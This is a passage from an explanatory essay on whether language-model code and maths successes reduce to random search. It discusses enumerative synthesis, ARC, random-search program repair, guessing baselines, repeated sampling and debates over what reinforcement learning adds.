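Each failure adds an input that later candidates must get right. Running a candidate on a few saved inputs is much faster than proving it correct, so the enumerative solver ESolver calls the prover only for candidates that get them all right, as *E3Solver* (2017) explains. This is no longer strictly blind enumeration, because earlier failures determine which expressions the solver discards.

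Finding the largest of several numbers takes much longer expressions. In the first competition, no solver could do it for four numbers. By 2017, solvers could do it for 21, with an expression of 1,621 parts that took 35 minutes to find. No enumerator could have reached an expression that long by trying whole expressions in order of size. EUSolver, which won the general track that year, enumerates small pieces instead. For example, it might find that x is right on some inputs and y on the others, and that the condition x ≤ y separates the two groups. It then assembles the pieces into a tree of if-then-else choices. This method can find long programs, but only when short pieces can be tested separately.

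### An enumerator and Codex on the same puzzles

*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan et al., 2021) compared an enumerator directly with language models. Each puzzle is a short Python function, and the task is to find an input that makes it return True. In one, the input must be a string that gives "Hello world" when it is reversed and "world" is added to the end. The function itself serves as the test, so any input that passes is by definition a solution.

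Their simplest enumerator builds programs from a grammar for a large part of Python, favouring short ones. It gives every grammar rule the same probability, except for a rule that copies a number or text from the puzzle, which gets extra weight. The enumerator therefore uses some information about the task, although it has no training.

Schuster and colleagues also trained two enumerators, one based on a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and one on a small neural network. Both learned which grammar rules to prefer by training on puzzles that the enumerators had already solved. The comparison used the 138 of 200 puzzles that the grammar could express.

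| Generator | Attempts per puzzle | Puzzles solved, out of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained enumerator | 10,000 | 38 |
| Untrained enumerator | 1,000,000 | about 53 |
| Enumerator with random forest | 1,000,000 | 68 |
| Enumerator with neural network | 1,000,000 | 76 |
| Codex, with its best prompts | 10,000 | 127 |

The untrained enumerator solved more than a quarter of the puzzles with 10,000 attempts per puzzle, which usually took less than a minute. Increasing the limit to a million attempts added only about 15 puzzles. With 10,000 attempts per puzzle, Codex solved about 74 more puzzles than the enumerator did with a million.

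Some of the programs the trained enumerators found are simpler than the human solution. One puzzle asks for a text whose digits add up to 679. The human solution works out how many nines will fit and adds the remainder, while the enumerators' solution is a string of 679 ones. For a puzzle about two intersecting lines, both trained enumerators returned the fixed answer [2022, 1], which is correct only for the numbers in that puzzle.

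When Codex also had descriptions in English, it solved 18.3% of a larger set of 397 puzzles with one attempt, 48.7% with ten, 69.1% with a hundred and 79.8% with a thousand. The puzzles varied widely in difficulty. With a thousand attempts, Codex solved 38 of 39 puzzles that ask it to reverse a simple operation, but only four of 23 classic puzzles and one of seven about games. The reference solutions average 30 parts for the reversal puzzles, 211 for the classic puzzles and 299 for the game puzzles.

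Schuster and colleagues also gave 21 programmers 30 puzzles, with six minutes per puzzle. Those with less than three years of Python experience solved 76% on average, and the others solved 87%. The older model GPT-3 solved 60% with up to 10,000 attempts, while Codex needed about a thousand attempts per puzzle to match the less experienced group. Puzzles that took people longer tended to take the models more attempts.

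These model scores are out of date, because language models have improved greatly since 2021. The untrained enumerator would score the same today with the same number of attempts, and faster computers would help it only a little.

One puzzle from the study shows how much an enumerator's success can depend on the notation used for its answers. The goal is to find a factor of a 60-digit number whose smallest factor other than 1 is 618,970,019,642,690,137,449,562,111. Trying the whole numbers in order at a billion a second would take longer than the age of the universe. But this factor equals `2**89-1`, which has seven characters, and typing every seven-character text at the same speed would take less than a day. Most 27-digit numbers have no description that short.

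### Coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles about grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. In 2020 the data-science site Kaggle held a contest on 100 hidden puzzles and allowed three guesses per puzzle.

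The winner, icecuber, wrote about 140 functions that transform grids. Icecuber's program searched short chains of these functions for ones that reproduced the examples. There are about 400 million chains of four functions, so specifying one takes about 29 bits. Testing chains against the examples was fast but imperfect, because a chain can fit all of them and still give the wrong answer for the new grid. The entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles.

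The organisers of the ARC Prize, a later contest on the same kind of puzzle, reviewed the 2020 results in their 2024 technical report. The 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force program search. The organisers concluded that a large part of the test set revealed little about general intelligence.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, leaves out puzzles that had proved vulnerable to brute force and adds ones in which several rules interact or a rule depends on the context, so the programs that solve them are longer. The third version consists of interactive games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules by acting, so there are no ready-made examples on which to test millions of programs.

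Language models have since far exceeded the 2020 scores. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a hidden set from ARC-AGI-1, within the organisers' spending limit. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which was built to resist brute force.

### Random bug fixes

Automated program repair starts with a program that fails at least one of its tests and looks for a change that makes it pass them all. GenProg, a well-known system, did this with a genetic algorithm, which kept the more successful changes, combined them and altered them further. In *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair*, Qi and colleagues (2014) asked whether the genetic algorithm helped. Their system, RSRepair, made similar changes but chose them at random, without learning from earlier attempts.

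Qi and colleagues compared RSRepair, which uses random search, with GenProg on 24 real bugs in seven programs. In 23 cases, RSRepair needed fewer trial patches and fewer test runs. It also prioritised the tests most likely to expose a bad patch, which helps explain why it needed fewer test runs, but not why it needed fewer patches. Qi and colleagues recommended comparing any proposed repair method based on an optimisation algorithm with random search.

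The result is a success for a nearly blind generator, but the generator relied on existing code. It deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the same program, rather than typing patches character by character, and it concentrated on the places that the failing tests pointed to. Suppose there are 100 suspicious places and 1,000 statements to copy. Each place allows one deletion, 1,000 insertions and 1,000 replacements, which makes about 200,000 possible changes, or 18 bits. Typing a new 30-character statement would take 197 bits. The search was smaller because the original programmers had already written most of what the patch needed. Some of these repairs may be false positives, since a patch can pass the tests without fixing the bug.

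### Does the credit belong to the language's designer?

In all these cases, the solution was short or made of short pieces that could be tested separately. Testing a candidate also took little compute, and the search used a language that made useful programs much more likely than random typing would. One can therefore reply to the monkey argument that the knowledge came from the language's designer and the search only retrieves it.

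The bit-manipulation task from the synthesis competition shows how far this reply is right. In ordinary Python, the solution can be written in 11 characters as `(x|x-1)+1&x`. Finding it among all texts of that length is a 72-bit search, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 180,000 years. The search is about 30 bits in the largest competition grammar and 17 in the smallest, which therefore removes 55 of the 72 bits. The smallest grammar contains only the operations that the solution needs, so its designer must have had a good idea of the answer and deserves most of the credit here.

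The reply is less convincing when the designer fixes the language before seeing the tasks. In three cases, the search found something the designer had not put in. Schuster and colleagues used a single Python grammar for all 138 puzzles, so it could not contain a separate hint for each one. Icecuber based the functions on a close study of the public ARC puzzles, but they also solved hidden ones. Massalin chose the list of instructions, but the four-instruction sign function the search found was shorter than anything a clever programmer was likely to write.

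The language therefore supplies some of the bits, and the search supplies the rest. In these examples, the blind or nearly blind searches supplied roughly 15 to 30 bits. This supports premise 2 of the monkey argument, but only for a generator with a well-chosen language.

A language model also gets its knowledge from outside, through training on code that people wrote, so it is more like the enumerator than the image of the monkey suggests. But someone has to build a suitable language for the enumerator in each new field, and the order in which it tries programs then depends little or not at all on the task. Codex used the same general training for every puzzle and adapted its guesses to each one. On the 138 puzzles that both could attempt, this was worth more than a hundredfold increase in the enumerator's attempts.

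## Guessing when the answer is short

On many benchmarks, the answer is a single number or name. A language model may write a page of reasoning first, but the test oracle checks only the last line. If the right answer is one of a thousand plausible ones, a generator that tries all thousand will find it, so the search is only about 10 bits. It doesn't require a specially designed language, and premise 2 of the monkey argument holds easily.

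### The commonest answers

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how far this kind of guessing goes. They suspected that models gain from repeated attempts partly because benchmark answers cluster on a few common values. For 128 problems from MATH, a set of difficult maths problems with short answers, they compared three ways to use k attempts:

1. Sample the model k times.
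2. Submit the k commonest answers in the benchmark's training set, without reading the question. The list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12, 10, and it is the same for every problem.
3. Sample the model a few times (1, 5 or 10), then use the remaining attempts on the commonest training answers.

With 1,000 attempts per problem, two of Meta's Llama 3 models had the following coverage:

| Strategy | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
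|---|---|---|
| Guesses only | 73% | 73% |
| Ten samples, then 990 guesses | 87% | 91% |
| 1,000 samples | 94% | 97% |

To separate the model's contribution from that of guessing, Yona and colleagues use a normalised score:

(model − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The score is 1 if the model solves everything, 0 if it does no better than guessing, and negative if it does worse. For Llama-3-70B, it is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or 0.89. Ten samples followed by guesses score 0.67.

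Yona and colleagues calculate that the ten samples and the guesses achieve 93% of the coverage gains with 1% of the computation. That figure compares 91% with 97%, so it includes the 73 points that guessing achieves alone. The larger model adds 24 points to guessing, and its first ten samples provide 18 of them, or three quarters. Yona and colleagues conclude that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. This is a little too strong, because the other 990 samples reduce the share of unsolved problems from 9% to 3%.

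The eight Pythia research models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, did much worse, and all scored below zero. Brown and colleagues found that one of them reached 57% coverage with 10,000 samples, but the list of common answers reaches 73% with a tenth as many attempts.

Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions by the largest Pythia model that the oracle had accepted, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one problem, two cyclists set out towards each other from 13 miles apart. The model's solution goes from "10 = 4x" to "x = 5", which happens to be the right answer. The faults vary in severity. One solution copies √26 as √27 where it makes no difference, and another, as printed, ends in 1729 when the correct answer is 14. Ten solutions are a small sample, but most of these successes look like luck. This also matters for training, because a common way to improve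 a model is to reward whole solutions whenever the final answer is right.

Stronger models seem to rely less on luck. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at 25 school maths problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its samples. They read every solution with a correct answer and found that 24 of the problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. This standard is easier to meet because one valid solution per problem is enough, however many others reached the answer by luck.

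### Whether the comparison is fair

The list has an advantage over the model because its 1,000 guesses are all different, while 1,000 samples from a model contain far fewer distinct answers. Even 1,000 random draws from 1,000 equally likely answers would produce only about 632 different ones. Pythia's negative scores therefore show that sampling it is a poor way to use 1,000 attempts, but they don't show that its answers are unrelated to the question. Yona and colleagues accept that a sampling method designed to produce more varied answers might beat the list by a wider margin.

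The list also draws on the training set's answers. To find out how much this helps, Yona and colleagues tried a simpler list, the positive whole numbers in order. It did about as well for roughly the first 100 attempts. After that, the list based on training answers did better because it also includes common fractions and negative numbers. Whole numbers make up 85% of the 100 most common training answers but only 49% of the 1,000 most common.

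Both methods depend on an oracle that already has the correct answer. Someone with a new maths problem doesn't have that answer, so a list of 1,000 candidates is of little use, whether it comes from a model or from counting. Programmers, however, can often write tests for a program before they have the program.

### Questions about people and places

Yona and colleagues repeated the experiment with four Google models from the Gemini and Gemma 2 families, using 128 factual questions from the EntityQuestions dataset. With enough attempts, guessing overtook all four models. Taking a few samples from a model and then guessing did better than either method alone.

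The guesser in this experiment was partly informed. It had a separate list of answers for each of 24 kinds of question, so it answered "What position does Diego Rivero play?" only with team positions. The training set contains only 52 different answers of that kind, and 1,000 attempts cover them all. For questions about the names of people's children, the training set has 9,608 different answers, and sampling the model worked better. The advantage of guessing thus depended largely on the number of possible answers.

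### Guessing baselines for newer results

Researchers often test models on AIME, an American maths competition. *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026) notes that every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guessing all 1,000 therefore solves every problem, and with that many guesses the normalised score is undefined because its denominator is zero.

Random guessing does well too, even though some guesses repeat. A program that drew 1,024 random numbers from 0 to 999 for each problem would solve 64% of them, or about 19 out of 30. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports coverage for the same number of samples. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 27 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 23 of the 30 from 2025, and a Gemma model solved 20 of the 2025 set. The Gemma result is almost what a random number generator would get. Coverage with this many samples can hardly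 distinguish the model from random guessing, so the result doesn't show that the model was guessing at random. The single-attempt success rate is much more informative, because a random number has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

The same paper examines how coverage changed after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers to maths problems. The trained Qwen model no longer solved two of the 2024 problems, which the original model had answered correctly three times and once in 1,024 samples. It newly solved two of the 2025 problems, answering one correctly 24 times and the other once. Random guessing would give one correct answer per problem on average, and three or more about 8% of the time. Only the 24 correct answers are clearly too many to explain by luck.

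These small differences matter in a debate about what reinforcement learning achieves. Yue and colleagues found that trained models do better with few attempts, but the original models overtake them with many. They concluded that training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new abilities. Two later papers argue that lucky answers distort this comparison.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The original model reached 100% coverage with 8,192 samples, but 100 random draws from the 30 answers would reach 97%. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of a model's samples are correct. Random draws from 30 answers are right about 3% of the time, so they would normally score zero at a threshold of 20%. On five types of maths problem, the original model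 reached the 20% threshold for 15% of problems and an 80% threshold for only 1%. The best of the trained versions reached these thresholds for 34% and 23% of problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On that measure, the trained model they tested outperformed the original at every sample count up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on that model's accuracy, which Wen and colleagues checked by hand on some solutions.

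### Multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, researchers usually allow one attempt per question, and the baseline is the score from picking options at random. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a simple model of such scores. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then

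a = K + (1 − K)c

and solving for K gives (a − c)/(1 − c), the same formula as the normalised score. A model that gets 70% on a test with four options would know 60% of the answers, and one in seven of its correct answers would be luck. This is only an approximation, because a model can also rule out some options or find a wrong one especially convincing.

The chance score can depend on the guessing method. In part of the security benchmark *CyberSOCEval* (2025), the model must select all the correct options out of six. A guesser that first picks the number of options at random scores 1.7%, but one that always selects two scores 2.9%, because two is the most common number of correct options.

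The baseline also rises if researchers run the same test many times and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, consider a researcher who tries t different prompts on a test of n questions. They argue that the fair comparison is with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right, the probability that all t of them do is F(k)^t. The expected best score is therefore

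(1/n) Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t]

with the sum running over k from 0 to n. For 100 questions with two options each, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average instead of 50%. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same score. This is a much smaller advantage than an oracle gives when it picks the best attempt at each question separately. Ten independent guesses at a two-option question include the right answer 99.9% of the time.

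Yauney and Mimno tested six fairly small language models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 prompts for each combination. They deliberately chose a difficult setting, with models compressed to low numerical precision. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the best of the random guessers. When they re-examined three sets of published results, between 3% and 10% of the above-chance scores fell below this stronger baseline.

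Repeating each question can expose random guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about a one in ten million chance of answering a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten.

### Agents that do nothing

Some benchmarks test agents, models that can take actions such as changing a booking. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has an agent deal with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. After each conversation, the oracle compares the company's database with the correct final state and, for some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text.

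Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that stops immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks, which gives it a normalised score of about −0.05. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it can find, in case the required text is in it. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

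Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, which requires an agent to succeed in all of k trials of the same task. The agent that does nothing still scores 38% on the airline tasks, however large k is, because it behaves the same way every time. Cover@τ has the same weakness, since a model that answers "2" to every maths problem is perfectly reliable on the problems whose answer is 2. A high reliability threshold rules out guessers whose answers vary, but fixed guesses need a separate baseline.

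Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, and make sure that an agent can't succeed by listing every possible answer. Their sample report for BIRD, a benchmark on which models write database queries, gives the do-nothing agent a score of 0%.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to programs

Yona and colleagues tested short answers, not programs. They say their baseline doesn't apply directly to tasks with longer or free-form outputs, but they expect most of their observations to hold for such tasks. Their example is the question "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" The answer, the giraffe, is not common in the training data, but one could reach it by listing land mammals.

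The answer in that example is still short and comes from a list of a few thousand, so guessing it means getting roughly 12 bits right. To produce even the 13-character program that averages a list, a random typist must get 85 bits right, and most useful programs are far longer. The thousand guesses that solve 73% of the MATH problems would cover almost none of a search space that size.

Yue and colleagues also treat guessing as a real problem for maths benchmarks, so they checked the reasoning by hand. But they consider it nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. That claim is too strong for very short programs, because the untrained enumerator of Schuster and colleagues solved dozens of programming puzzles. For longer programs, it agrees with the arithmetic of random typing, provided the tests reject wrong programs.

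For code, the closest equivalent of Yona and colleagues' baseline would be to submit the thousand most common functions from a training set to every task, without reading the description. This might solve some tasks that need only a standard one-line function. But no list written in advance is likely to contain the solution to a task that combines several requirements in an unusual way.

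## Sampling a language model many times

Premise 4 of the monkey argument is that AI systems succeed by the same kind of process as a random typist. Plain repeated sampling is the fairest test of this premise because the language model, like the typist, makes independent attempts that an oracle only accepts or rejects. The two can therefore differ only in their chance of success per attempt and in how much that chance depends on the task.

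### Up to ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling helps on five sets of tasks. GSM8K has primary-school maths problems with short answers, and MATH has harder ones. The other three sets are 130 theorems to prove in Lean, 140 programming-contest problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real issues from software projects on GitHub. To resolve an issue, the model has to edit the project's code so that its unit tests pass.

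The budget was 10,000 samples per problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where it was 250. Each SWE-bench Lite sample is a whole session in which the model searches and edits the code using a software framework.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
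| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts per issue, a much weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system at the time, which solved 43% with one attempt per issue.

These gains depend on having an oracle. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem without an oracle, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers (a reward model). Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

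### Short answers and whole programs

A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters found the right answer to more than half of the MATH problems. But on the contest problems, the Pythia models, including one with 12 billion parameters, together generated 11.2 million programs, and none passed.

The number of attempts per problem was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. A fixed list of common answers does even better than Pythia on MATH, but no comparable list exists for programs. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has learned little about a subject can still guess a short answer, but it has almost no chance of guessing a working program. Gemma-2B, which is far smaller than the largest Pythia model, solved about ten of the 140 contest problems.

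Most of Pythia's rare successes came with faulty reasoning, but a stronger model's seem to be mostly sound. Brown and colleagues graded 105 Llama-3-8B-Instruct solutions that reached the accepted answer to GSM8K problems, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90%. Fifteen of the solutions were for problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time. Of these 15, eleven were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

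### How many bits the model supplies

On average, one in 5,000 of Gemma-2B's contest programs passed, which makes a pass 12.3 bits improbable. A uniform typist needs 79 bits just to produce `int(input())`, the 12 characters Python programs usually use to read a whole number. If the shortest program that solves a contest problem has 100 characters, typing it is 657 bits improbable, and allowing for alternative programs changes that little. This gives the model an advantage of more than 600 bits on a single attempt, and making 10,000 attempts adds another 13 bits.

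However, an average success rate can be misleading when some problems are much harder than others. If Gemma-2B had a one-in-5,000 chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts at each would solve 86% of them, but it solved 7%. The average implies that about 280 of the 1.4 million programs it wrote passed, and all of those were for the same ten or so problems. Roughly one program in 360 passed on those ten (8.5 bits), while none of the 1.3 million programs for the other 130 did.

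Converting an average rate into bits also understates how improbable success is on a typical problem. The three HumanEval problems described earlier have an average success rate of 36%, or 1.5 bits. Converted separately, their rates are 0.2, 2.6 and 7.6 bits, an average of 3.5. A comparison with a typist should therefore include the bits for each problem, or at least how widely they vary.

Brown and colleagues also found that models of the same family have similarly shaped curves on a given task when coverage is plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples. A better model's curve has nearly the same shape but lies further to the left. If one model needs 16 times as many samples as another to reach 20% coverage, it needs about 16 times as many to reach 40%. Within a family, a better model's advantage on a given task, measured in bits, is therefore roughly constant across coverage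 levels.

### Why coverage climbs slowly

For a problem with success rate p, the chance (1 − p)^k that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially, so one might expect the share of unsolved problems to shrink exponentially too. Brown and colleagues instead found that coverage often follows

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

with a and b both negative. When coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems then falls roughly as a power of k, which is much slower.

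Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to differences between problems. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems with per-attempt success rates well above 1/k and failed those with rates well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore close to the share of problems with rates below about 1/k. How fast that share falls as k grows depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains.

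Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. For a single problem with a success rate of one half, it would be 0.2% after nine attempts and about 10^−30 after 99.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems with success rates near p is proportional to p^(c−1) for small p, then the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^−c. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. With c = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve the number of unsolved problems. To check this explanation, they examined the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law.

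A smooth coverage curve therefore doesn't show that the model improves over repeated attempts, because its chance of solving each problem is the same on every attempt. The curve also doesn't separate ability from luck, since many of Pythia's successes on MATH were lucky and their average still follows the power law.

### Rates too small to measure

Sampling can't directly measure the success rate on many of the hardest problems. If all n attempts fail, one can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%. Ten thousand failures on one contest problem put the rate below 0.03%. A Pythia model failed all 1.4 million attempts across 140 problems, which by the same calculation puts its average rate below about two in a million and makes a pass at least 19 bits improbable. The true rate could be much lower, and on some problems it could be exactly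 zero, because Brown and colleagues sampled contest programs with the same 95% cut-off that Chen and colleagues used for Codex, under which the most unlikely tokens are never sampled.

This matters when predicting results for a larger number of samples. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compares success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. At either rate, the chance of no pass in 256 samples is at least 77%. In 4,096 samples, the chance of at least one pass is 98% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower.

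Schaeffer and colleagues get around part of this difficulty by estimating the spread of success rates across the whole benchmark:

1. Draw n samples for each problem and count the passes.
2. Choose a flexible family of curves for the distribution of success rates, such as a rescaled beta distribution.
3. Fit the curve to the counts, so that the portion below 1/n matches the share of problems without a pass.
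4. Use the fitted curve to calculate average coverage for any number of attempts.

The method doesn't require knowing the rate for any particular unsolved problem. In tests on artificial data with a known power law exponent, it estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of ordinary curve fitting, so it needed between a hundred and ten thousand times less sampling for the same accuracy.

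Such estimates still assume a shape for the curve below 1/n, where there are no observations. Yang tested a related method by fitting distributions to 256 samples per problem for a small maths model and five further-trained versions of it. Yang recorded predictions of how far ahead or behind each version would be, then drew 4,096 new samples on the hardest problems. All 45 measured differences fell inside the predicted 90% ranges. But at 4,096 attempts the ranges were about six percentage points wide, roughly ten times the differences, and the central prediction had the wrong sign for two of the five versions. Yang concludes that a fit to n samples is reliable up to about n attempts and that claims about much larger budgets need sampling at those budgets.

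Someone who already has a correct program can also calculate how likely the model is to write that exact text. The model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole program. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A 200-token program with a perplexity of 1.1 has a probability of 2^-27.5, so that exact text would appear about once in 190 million samples. This probability is a lower bound on the success rate, and often a very loose one, because the same solution with different variable names or spacing would also pass.

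### Equal budgets for small and large models

Allowing a small model more attempts than a large one is fair if both use the same amount of computation. A sample from Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes roughly nine times as much computation as one from the 8B version, so the small model can make about nine attempts for each attempt by the large one. On a hard problem, the small model does better if its success rate per attempt is more than about a ninth of the large model's. Measured in bits, the large model does better only if it raises the log-probability of success by more than about three bits.

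Brown and colleagues found that, at equal computation, the 8B model always had higher coverage than the 70B model on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean theorems, but the 70B model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. This fits the Pythia result, in that extra attempts were a poorer substitute for a better model when the output had to be a whole program.

Prices can favour repeated sampling more strongly. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite using the same software framework:

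| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These models and prices are from 2024, but the reasoning still applies. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts by the DeepSeek model would cost $1.80 per issue. Premise 2 of the monkey argument therefore easily holds for this model, at least in terms of money, even though it fails for the typist.

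### o1 at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the contest behind Bender's remark about a million monkeys, show how much attempts and selection can contribute to a score. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, and a program that handles only some groups of tests earns part of the points. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* gives three scores for a version of o1 with extra training in programming:

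| Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random from the model's samples | 156 |
| 50 | By a selection procedure | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection | 362 |

The selection procedure ranked candidates by a learned score and by their results on the contest's public tests and on tests the model wrote. Under the rules for human contestants, it added 57 points to the random-choice score. Raising the limit to 10,000 submissions instead added 206 points to that score and took the model past the gold-medal threshold.

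Bender is therefore right that the number of attempts matters a great deal. A report of the gold-medal score that left out the 10,000 submissions would have been seriously misleading. But going from 50 to 10,000 attempts adds only 7.6 bits. A uniform typist with 10,000 attempts could exhaust every text of two characters. The model earned 156 points from just 50 of its programs chosen at random, because of its own success rate.

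### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

That success rate comes partly from training that also uses repeated sampling. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at each training problem, an oracle marks them, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A sceptic could say the search has merely moved from testing to training. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or only makes existing successes more frequent, and a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate fundamental and unresolved.

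Yue and colleagues argue that this kind of training only makes successes more frequent. They followed one model from Alibaba's Qwen family through 450 training steps on competition maths. On problems it had not trained on, its single-attempt success rate rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, a gain of about 1.5 bits, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on easier problems. Reinforcement learning corrected a small model's answers to 29 GSM8K problems, but the original model could already reach the right answer to each within 64 samples.

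Wen and colleagues object that lucky guesses inflate the original model's coverage. They also argue that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning indirectly. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, it earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common. This condition can fail when a model often reasons in an unsound way that happens to give right answers. The trained model's advantage was clear on the AIME competition problems, slight on two easier sets that the original model could solve within a few tries, and absent on a set with many physics problems.

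Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on code, where lucky guesses can't easily explain the results. In a block of about 50 contest problems for which they list results, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, 19 of which the original also solved. As evidence against this pattern, Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, which kept its lead over the model it was trained from on a later version of the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

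Recent work makes the pattern look less general than it did in 2025. Two coverage curves can cross by chance, so Yang developed a test for whether a crossing is real and used it to re-examine four of the trained maths models that Yue and colleagues had used. The original model overtook the trained one in all four cases, but only one crossing passed the test, narrowly, and it no longer passed after a correction for the number of comparisons. In a larger experiment with 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found real crossings for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, but none for two models with 7 billion.

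Yang's results on 542 programming problems depended on the maximum response length. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, two trained models did better than their original model with one attempt and did not do significantly worse with more attempts. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, which cut off half of the original model's responses and between 61% and 82% of the trained models', both trained models did significantly worse at every number of attempts up to 64. The limit can therefore change which model looks better, so a study that doesn't report it is hard to interpret.

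*LUMOS* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On HumanEval, the two versions of a 13-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with one attempt (45.3% for reinforcement learning and 44.8% for fine-tuning). With eight attempts, fine-tuning led 59.0% to 54.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning was slightly ahead with eight attempts. This is evidence against a large, general benefit for code, but eight attempts are too few to show which problems a model cannot solve.

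When trained models lose coverage, they seem to lose it on a small number of problems. In Yang's experiment, the original model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. For both of the 1.5-billion-parameter models with real crossings, there were 33 problems out of 1,060 that the original solved at least once and the trained model never solved. Without those 33, the crossings disappear. On these problems, more than half of a trained model's responses typically gave the same wrong answer.

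*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that if a model divides its attempts among strategies that specialise in different problems, any update that raises its average single-attempt success rate must lower its success on some problem. The theorem doesn't apply when one strategy is better than the rest on every problem.

### Learning to solve problems that had no successes

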